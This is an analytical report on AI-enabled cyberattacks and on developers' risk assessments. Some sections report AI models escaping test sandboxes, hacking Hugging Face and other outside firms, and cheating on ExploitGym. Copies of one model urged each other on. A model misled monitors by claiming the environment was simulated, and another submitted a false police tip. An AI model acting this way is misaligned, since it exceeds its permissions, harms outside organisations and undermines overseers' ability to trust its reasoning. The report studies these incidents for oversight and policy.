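A developer that delays a wider release gives its rivals time to catch up. One month after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the two models were roughly on par, although Mythos scored slightly higher on one major test. Customers who can't buy one model may soon be able to buy another that is nearly as good.

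A serious attack could cost the developer far more than a few months of sales, because customers might leave and a government might restrict its products. If an early release would earn $200 million in extra profit but raise the chance of such an attack by one percentage point, waiting would make financial sense for the developer only if the attack would cost it more than $20 billion. Hospitals, banks and other victims would bear much of the damage, so a release that is profitable for the developer may still be bad for everyone else.

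Competition gives developers less reason to delay a release. If a rival will release an equally capable model next month, a developer that waits prevents only a month of misuse but may lose customers for much longer. Reputation is still a reason to wait, because the public is likely to blame the company whose model was used in an attack, even if the attackers could have used another.

Commercial interests can also encourage a developer to keep a model restricted for too long. Approved customers have little reason to ask for wider access if it would help their competitors, and the developer can charge them a high price. Nolan cites early estimates that Mythos could cost about five times as much as Opus. So far, however, Anthropic has widened access quickly, quadrupling the number of approved organisations and releasing a public version within about two months.

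Restricting a model also does not guarantee that only approved customers will use it. A small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. A developer can therefore give up sales by restricting access and still have to explain unauthorised use.

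## Recorded attacks and unauthorised intrusions

The attackers whom developers have caught mostly used models that anyone can buy. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found no cyberattack among them that used a Mythos-class model. Anthropic's restrictions may partly explain this, but the public had access to such a model for less than three of those nine months.

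In several other cases in 2026, models under test broke into the systems of outside companies without anyone intending an attack. Most of the victims that Anthropic later contacted had not noticed the intrusions.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then demanded money to keep it private. The model did much of the technical work, but a person directed the operation throughout. Anthropic called this "vibe hacking", in which the attacker sets a general goal and leaves the model to work out the details.

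A month later the company detected an espionage campaign that needed much less human direction. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and built a scaffold around Claude Code. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the work, from surveying networks to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The group broke into a small number of its targets and took private data.

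Anthropic's automated checks flagged the activity, and investigators then looked at many requests together. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said they could not judge the requests one at a time because "a single prompt might be malicious, might be ethical". The operators had lied to Claude about the purpose of the work. According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, some experts were shocked that such a crude deception succeeded. Klein replied that people can deceive every model this way, so Anthropic does not rely on refusals alone.

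Other security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", the traces of an intruder that organisations can search for in their own systems. Analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski pointed out that the attackers' tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that what was new was how the model coordinated them and how many targets it could handle. Anthropic had also overstated the speed of the attack, and a day after publication it corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

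The estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work does not measure the quality of that work. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several cases. Other companies can use them to look for the same attackers, but not to check how much of an attack Claude carried out, because only Anthropic has the records that show this.

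### Spies, students and extortionists in 2026

The most extensive operation in the September report targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says the evidence fits public reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operators copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

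Claude helped at every stage, including running commands inside victims' systems and organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware, and altered the malware when they had. The human operators mostly refined the agents' instructions. Anthropic argues that this makes it easier, "at least in theory", for attackers to recover from being detected. Microsoft had described one of the group's techniques in July, which partly corroborates the operation but not Claude's role in it.

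Criminals suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, attacked companies in several industries. They stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One attacker broke into a software provider, stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and collected access credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says that AI agents did nearly all of that work. The operators often didn't understand the systems they had broken into, and they left the details to the model.

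One attacker in this group claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. Checking users for a record of legitimate security work would not necessarily have stopped this person.

A third group, Chinese-speaking and probably based in Changsha, included two undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive security job. The group targeted about 50 organisations and obtained student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also had Claude search security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of these may not be real, as with the flaws that Anthropic's own models report, but the group did confirm several zero-days in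 a security product in its own laboratory.

In two smaller operations, attackers used stolen access to AI. In the spring, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from paying customers. A Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed. Anthropic says attackers took all these keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

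Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these operations and shared information with the authorities and other companies. It acknowledges that the cases are unusual and that it chose them because they were notable.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users had asked for help writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used Claude to move through a network after breaking in, which suggests that most users wanted help preparing an attack rather than an agent to carry it out.

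The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests related to work inside a victim's network became more common, while requests to develop tools fell. Technical skill correlated weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score.

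Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. The sample includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic had enough detail to classify. The score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack succeeded, so the 56% is not the share of attacks that succeeded. The researchers conclude that more attackers are using AI, but the rise they document is in the proportion of accounts rated higher risk, not in the number of attackers.

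### A zero-day that Google attributes to AI

Google can observe attackers through its Gemini models and through Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for clients. In February 2026 Google reported that several state-backed groups were using Gemini at multiple stages of their attacks, including choosing targets and writing code. ThaiCERT, Thailand's government response team, passed on the warning in *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026). By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI.

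The May report described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. A criminal group planned to use it against many organisations that ran a popular administration tool. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. Google says its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that mistakes in how the criminals implemented the exploit probably interfered with its use.

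SiliconANGLE slightly overstates the evidence by calling this the first confirmed case. Google has high confidence in its conclusion and does not believe the group used Gemini, according to a Fortune report quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. If the group did not use Gemini, Google had no record of the group's conversations with a model and had to infer the model's role from other evidence.

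### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark that measures whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits. The models had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI believed they could not reach the internet. They reached it through a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's supporting software, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

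OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts most of the blame on a research model that the company never intended to release. Copies of this model, which were supposed to work separately, left messages for one another and divided up the work. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained complete control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, repeated one of the exploits and put some private test data in a public dataset. Other copies took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

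Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and the company linked its models to the intrusion the next day. It had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams had noticed models reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand how serious the problem was.

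The difficulty of the test seems to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks they discussed in their messages. Most of the copies had already found the secret answer by cheating. They continued because the published version of ExploitGym also checks whether a model used the intended flaw. OpenAI's internal version did not check this, so the rest of the intrusion could not have raised their scores.

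Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to disclose more. In August, OpenAI published a full technical report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the models' conduct.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to the many news reports that said the models had "gone rogue", because the phrase shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They say the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex routes through a computer system. They are right about OpenAI's responsibility, but their account of what the models did is incomplete. Some copies wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised or unethical,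 and stopped. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after a different copy sent it a message to go ahead. If the instructions alone explained the intrusion, copies with the same kind of task would probably not have disagreed about whether to continue.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations during tests. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, six months before the intrusion at Hugging Face. In all four cases, a test partner's environment was open to the internet by mistake, although Anthropic had instructed Claude that it had no internet access.

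| Model | What it did | What it did when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
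| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used a security company's credentials | Continued, repeatedly stating that the environment was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

In July Anthropic said the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's conduct matches what its developer intends). Claude had been told that everything was simulated, and its written reasoning suggested that it believed this. The company was also encouraged that the newest model had stopped by itself.

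Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in September. It reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence and found that Mythos 5 continued its attack even when the signs that the systems were real were clearer, and stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The newest model continued in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company also admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

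In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but a simulation may not reliably predict how a model behaves on the real internet. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases.

Other testers have had similar problems. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a wrongly configured test can't explain those actions. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite Meta's August disclosure that its AI had hacked another company.

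### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder on a site run by the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and, unlike the models in the hacking tests, had not been asked to attack anything. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The site marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

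The false homicide tip that a Claude model sent to Philadelphia police was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude models had also exploited flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Another model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

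The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies, notified each agency, and switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detected such actions.

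### Why safeguards now cover the model as well as the user

Safeguards against misuse usually look for harmful requests. That would not have been enough in these cases, because the people giving the instructions were authorised testers who meant no harm. In Philadelphia, the task did not involve security. Developers can catch this kind of failure only by checking what the model does after it receives the request.

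Both companies had left gaps in this area. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many models in training, but not in the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, though OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. The company now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) extends it to every use of Astra as an agent. Anthropic has added a check that can block a model's attempt to escape a test before it happens.

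A model's written reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the three incidents it had reported in July, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model had stated that everything was simulated. Other monitors that could block actions as they happened caught it.

### What developers cannot see

A developer's threat report covers only its own service. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could see only how people used Claude, but it thought attackers probably used other frontier models in similar ways. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer, so the published cases could understate the use of open-weight models.

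Stolen keys make the record less reliable even within one service, because an attacker's requests appear to come from the customer who owns the key. Anthropic also found a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, so some attackers may not know which model they are using.

Developers also choose what to publish. Their reports leave out the successful attacks they never detected and the many dull cases they did, which makes the average case look more serious and easier to stop than it probably is. Publication also has commercial benefits, since a report can reassure customers that the developer is vigilant, and an impressive attack advertises the model. Woodward and Rogoyski count warnings about dangerous models among the announcements that developers use to attract investment. In the same September report, Anthropic accused seven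 Chinese labs, some of them direct competitors, of copying its models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

These motives fit poorly with some of the companies' disclosures, including that Anthropic retracted its own explanation and that OpenAI missed warnings. Hugging Face's account is especially valuable because the company, as the victim, had its own records and detected the intrusion before OpenAI did.

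### Whether attacks are faster or more frequent

Some of the recorded attacks were very fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But skilled intruders worked quickly before they had AI, and a few notable cases cannot show how much the typical attack has changed.

The best general figure is the average time to exploit a flaw, which Kroah-Hartman reports had already fallen to 5 days by 2024, before models could build exploits unaided. The rise in risk scores among accounts banned by Anthropic is more recent, but those accounts belonged to people who were already using AI for malicious purposes. Neither figure measures how often attacks occur.

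Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August that basic security failings still accounted for most successful intrusions, and that AI did not yet create access where security was sound. The claim about AI already looks too strong, since OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face and the French-speaking activist used one against at least four websites. AI could still have a large effect even if most intrusions rely on basic failings, because a model can search thousands of organisations for them.

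AI has clearly done much of the work in some attacks, but nobody has shown that it has increased the number or speed of attacks overall. To show this, investigators would have to know which attackers used a model and how many of them would have succeeded without one. A victim's records usually show which commands an intruder ran, but not whether a person or a model wrote them.

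## Uplift trials, risk models and official forecasts

A model that can break into a practice network does no harm until someone uses it against a real one. To estimate how much harm would follow, researchers usually multiply four numbers:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| | Without a model | With a model | With a model and better defences |
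|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $324 million | $108 million |

In the second column, no factor rises by more than half, but the harm more than triples because the increases multiply. A model might bring in beginners who would otherwise have given up, save attackers time between attempts, find flaws they would have missed and pick out the most valuable data to steal. In the third column, defenders patch faster and keep better backups, which cancels nearly all the increase.

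Most attacks have several steps, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, it succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that raises every step to 60% raises the overall chance to about 8%, while one that makes a single step certain only doubles it to 6%. But if attackers fail at one particular step 99% of the time, a model that solves that step makes the whole attack a hundred times more likely to succeed.

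### Trials with and without a model

Researchers measure uplift directly by giving the same tasks to people with and without a model. Very few such trials exist for hacking, and their results differ.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI on three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, even with AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

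Most of the trial's results were not statistically significant, meaning chance could explain them. If participants were split about evenly between the two skill levels, each of the four groups had around 40 people, and a comparison between groups of that size has a margin of error of up to 22 points. The novices' 18-point gain would then be compatible with both no effect and a gain of 40 points.

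Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it sped up every task. In the formula above, this would mainly increase the number of attackers. Safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Models refused at least one request from half of them, and 40% of those refused needed at least three follow-ups.

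The participants used chatbots from 2025, and their results were soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no real security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process froze. They did not repeat the trial with volunteers, so they did not directly measure how much the newer tool would help a novice, but the user's skill matters much less when the model can do the whole task.

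A trial published in November 2026 gives much stronger evidence of uplift. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code with a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical practice network and report its weaknesses.

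People with the model reported an average of 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without it, and did better than their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model found a weakness on an internal machine, which outsiders could not reach directly, compared with three of the 20 without it, a difference of 50 percentage points with a margin of error of roughly 26 points. But the person with the best individual score worked without a model.

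Yu and colleagues also ran the model alone. It made 22 findings, more than the average person using it, but never got into the internal network. The people seem to have contributed mostly by directing the model. They intervened 1,131 times, nearly half the time to tell it what to do next.

The model also made testers more likely to attack systems they had no permission to touch. Fifteen of the 20 people with the model did so at least once, compared with two of those without it. The group with the model made 505 such attempts and the other group made 8, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. This drawback reduces the model's value to defenders more than to attackers, because professionals who stray outside the agreed targets could break a contract or the law, and criminals have no agreed targets.

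It is still unclear whether novices or experts gain more. RAND's results suggest that novices do, but results from a hacking competition run by Hack The Box suggest the opposite. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that 120 of the 1,078 teams used AI agents. These teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the others overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Agents were not assigned to teams at random, so the elite teams that used them may have been better prepared. Both patterns could also be real, since novices may gain most when the difficulty is getting started, and experts when someone has to notice that an agent is going wrong.

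### From benchmark scores to dollars

Trials can't measure how many people would take up hacking or how much damage they would do, so researchers ask experts to estimate those parts of the formula.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by the most capable states. It uses data on past attacks to estimate yearly losses without AI, then estimates how each factor in the calculation would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

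Nine security experts made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again, a procedure known as the Delphi method. The researchers drew many random combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible losses. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts.

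According to these estimates, the AI available in autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs, and lowered them in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original data and so left out some of the most expensive outcomes. Across the nine scenarios, AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

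In the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases in losses than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. This seems right, because the total depends so heavily on who supplies the estimates. The exercise is more useful for showing where experts disagree. The human experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed.

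In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI study one kind of attack in more depth, the worm, which is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion.

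They argue that the main thing would-be attackers lack is an "elite exploit", their term for one that gives extensive remote control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency and appeared within two months of the leak. This suggests that other attackers could manage the remaining steps once they had the exploit.

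Between July 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed 17 to 21 people at a time. Some were security experts and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In the second world:

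- the expected damage from the first major worm of the year was about $1–10 billion higher
- the total expected damage from all such worms in 2026 was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars
- the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

Halstead and Righetti treat these numbers as orders of magnitude, because the sample was small and individual answers varied widely. The estimates also assume that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards. No model had clearly met that condition when they wrote, and even the open-weight Kimi K3 achieved no code execution on ExploitBench. Turning these estimates into a forecast requires multiplying them by the chance that the condition will be met. If that chance were a hypothetical 20% for a given year, the extra $1–10 billion would become $200 million to $2 billion.

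### What governments predicted

In 2024 the NCSC forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. It thought more sophisticated uses were highly likely to remain limited to attackers with substantial resources.

The NCSC published its next forecast, which runs to 2027, in May 2025. It again expected that AI would make intrusions more efficient and would "almost certainly" make attacks more frequent and intense. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable if defences did not keep up. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, and "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%. The NCSC also warned of a growing divide between organisations that keep pace with attackers and those that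 fall behind.

In eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated corporate attack to completing more than half of it, according to a March 2026 NCSC article summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski. None had finished it. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how software functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. Their attacks also tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

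Part of this picture was out of date within two months, because by May a public model, GPT-5.5, had finished AISI's simulated corporate attack. The observation about noise may hold for longer, since models have improved less at stealth than at other skills. But at least one espionage group has already used AI agents to help its malware avoid detection.

The 2024 forecast about sophisticated uses was reasonably accurate for the period it covered. A state-backed group ran the first largely autonomous espionage campaign in September 2025. But by the summer of 2026, Anthropic had also caught students and extortionists using its models in sophisticated ways.

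Forecasts of model capabilities have mostly been too cautious. In the worm survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to make elite exploits widely achievable in 2029, and the median expert in 2031. Halstead and Righetti now describe both dates as conservative.

Forecasts of harm are harder to score. The NCSC did not say how many more attacks it expected, and nobody has a reliable count of the attacks AI made possible. Insurance claims provide a partial check. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) reports that the insurer's losses in the first half of the year still came mainly from human error, and that the most prominent AI attacks in that period led to no claims from its customers. It also reports that AI was making phishing and similar deceptions much more effective, which fits Murray and colleagues' result for amateurs. The claims do not suggest a sudden rise in losses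 from new kinds of attack, but one insurer's customers are not a random sample of victims and may have better security than most.

### Why attackers might gain more

Most of these estimates assume that defences stay roughly as they are, although defenders can use the same models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the usual reason to expect attackers to gain more: they need only one successful exploit, while defenders must guard every route. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. Automation that makes many attempts practical therefore helps even an attacker whose tools usually fail.

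Defenders cannot tolerate as many failures as attackers can. A hospital can't install a patch that might switch off its equipment, and someone usually has to approve the change. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists bureaucracy and this need for reliability among defenders' disadvantages. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers gaining more, at least in the short term.

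*Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the best models may become too expensive for defenders to run on all their systems, while an attacker can afford to run one on a single promising part of them.

### Why defenders might gain more

The cost argument is weaker for widely used software, because its maker can search the code once for every customer. For example, OpenAI's $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel covered code that Linux users share. The argument is stronger for things that differ between organisations, such as passwords, settings and programs written for internal use, because each organisation has to pay to check its own.

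Besides searching their code before release, software makers can remove whole classes of flaws. When they keep finding the same mistake, they can change how they write the program so that nobody can make it again, which also removes flaws that no one has found. An attacker's exploit, by contrast, loses much of its value once the maker fixes the flaw.

The attacker's advantage of needing only one success ends with the first break-in. After that, an intruder usually has to take many further steps, and defenders may need to notice only one of them. If an attack needs ten steps and each has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, defenders will detect it 89% of the time. Models can help with detection too. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on using AI to detect threats as well as to strengthen systems in advance. But an alarm is useful only if a person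 or software responds before the intruder has finished.

British officials have said that frontier AI could help both attackers and defenders. Futurescot reports that the NCSC warned it could shift the balance towards attackers, and that the agency plans to use AI agents to find weaknesses and contain break-ins automatically. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, thinks the long-term effect of AI on finding flaws could be positive if technology suppliers use it. His director of operations, Paul Chichester, gave some early evidence in June, when he said that government teams were using models to find flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). These views are compatible if attackers benefit immediately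 and defenders benefit only after fixing the flaws they find.

### Patching speed, old equipment and basic security

The balance therefore depends heavily on how long that takes. If a company installs a patch 30 days after its release, and attackers need 5 days to build an exploit from it, the company is exposed for 25 days. In April, CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find flaws and build exploits from months to hours. If the attackers needed only hours, the company would be exposed for almost 30 days, which is not much worse than before. If it also installed patches within a week, it would be exposed for less than 7 days. Attackers have already made most of the time savings they can on known flaws, so defenders now have more room to improve.

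That calculation doesn't apply to equipment that never receives patches, such as an old factory controller whose maker has gone out of business. Each newly discovered flaw remains exploitable until the owner replaces the machine or disconnects it from the network. Faster patches also don't help against a zero-day, so an organisation facing one has to rely on limiting what an intruder can reach.

Basic security also matters. The NCSC attributed most ransomware incidents to poor security habits, not sophisticated techniques, in *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, a release about its 2024 forecast. An attacker who can use a stolen password does not need an expensive exploit. In June 2026, NCSC New Zealand (2026) still recommended effective security controls as the best defence against the flaws that frontier models are finding.

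Developers can affect the balance by giving defenders access first. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving vetted defenders access to a model four months before its open-weight release. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but several people doubted that four months would be enough. Open-source maintainers have been slow to fix the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, which supports that doubt.

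## Company risk thresholds and release decisions

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can say with confidence how much harm it will do. Several developers prepare for that decision by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which they promise stronger protection. Setting them early helps because a developer with a finished model and a rival about to launch has a reason to relax its rules.

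Nobody can directly measure a model's ability to attack well-defended systems, so developers infer it from tests, most of which they choose and run themselves.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes the obstacles that now limit how many attacks people can carry out, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations.

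A model is Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many well-defended, real-world critical systems. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry out the whole attack.

A High model would mostly increase the number of familiar attacks, while a Critical one would create a threat with no clear precedent. OpenAI promises safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, because someone could steal the model or it could do damage by itself. Under the framework, OpenAI will also halt further development until it has specified what protection a Critical model needs.

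OpenAI designed these levels for extreme outcomes. It defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage, so an attack would have to cause more than ten times as much to meet this definition on damage alone.

To rate a model, OpenAI's staff first run automated tests and compare the scores with levels chosen beforehand. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses, and treat the results as a minimum estimate of its capability, since an attacker with a better scaffold might achieve more with it. Experts may then investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

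OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out a second set of levels and explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. Its top cyber tier has almost the same wording as Critical, but the risks it covers start at about 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The framework also describes how OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This cautious practice became important for Astra.

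### What other developers promise

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, define them as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company reviews a "safety case", a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

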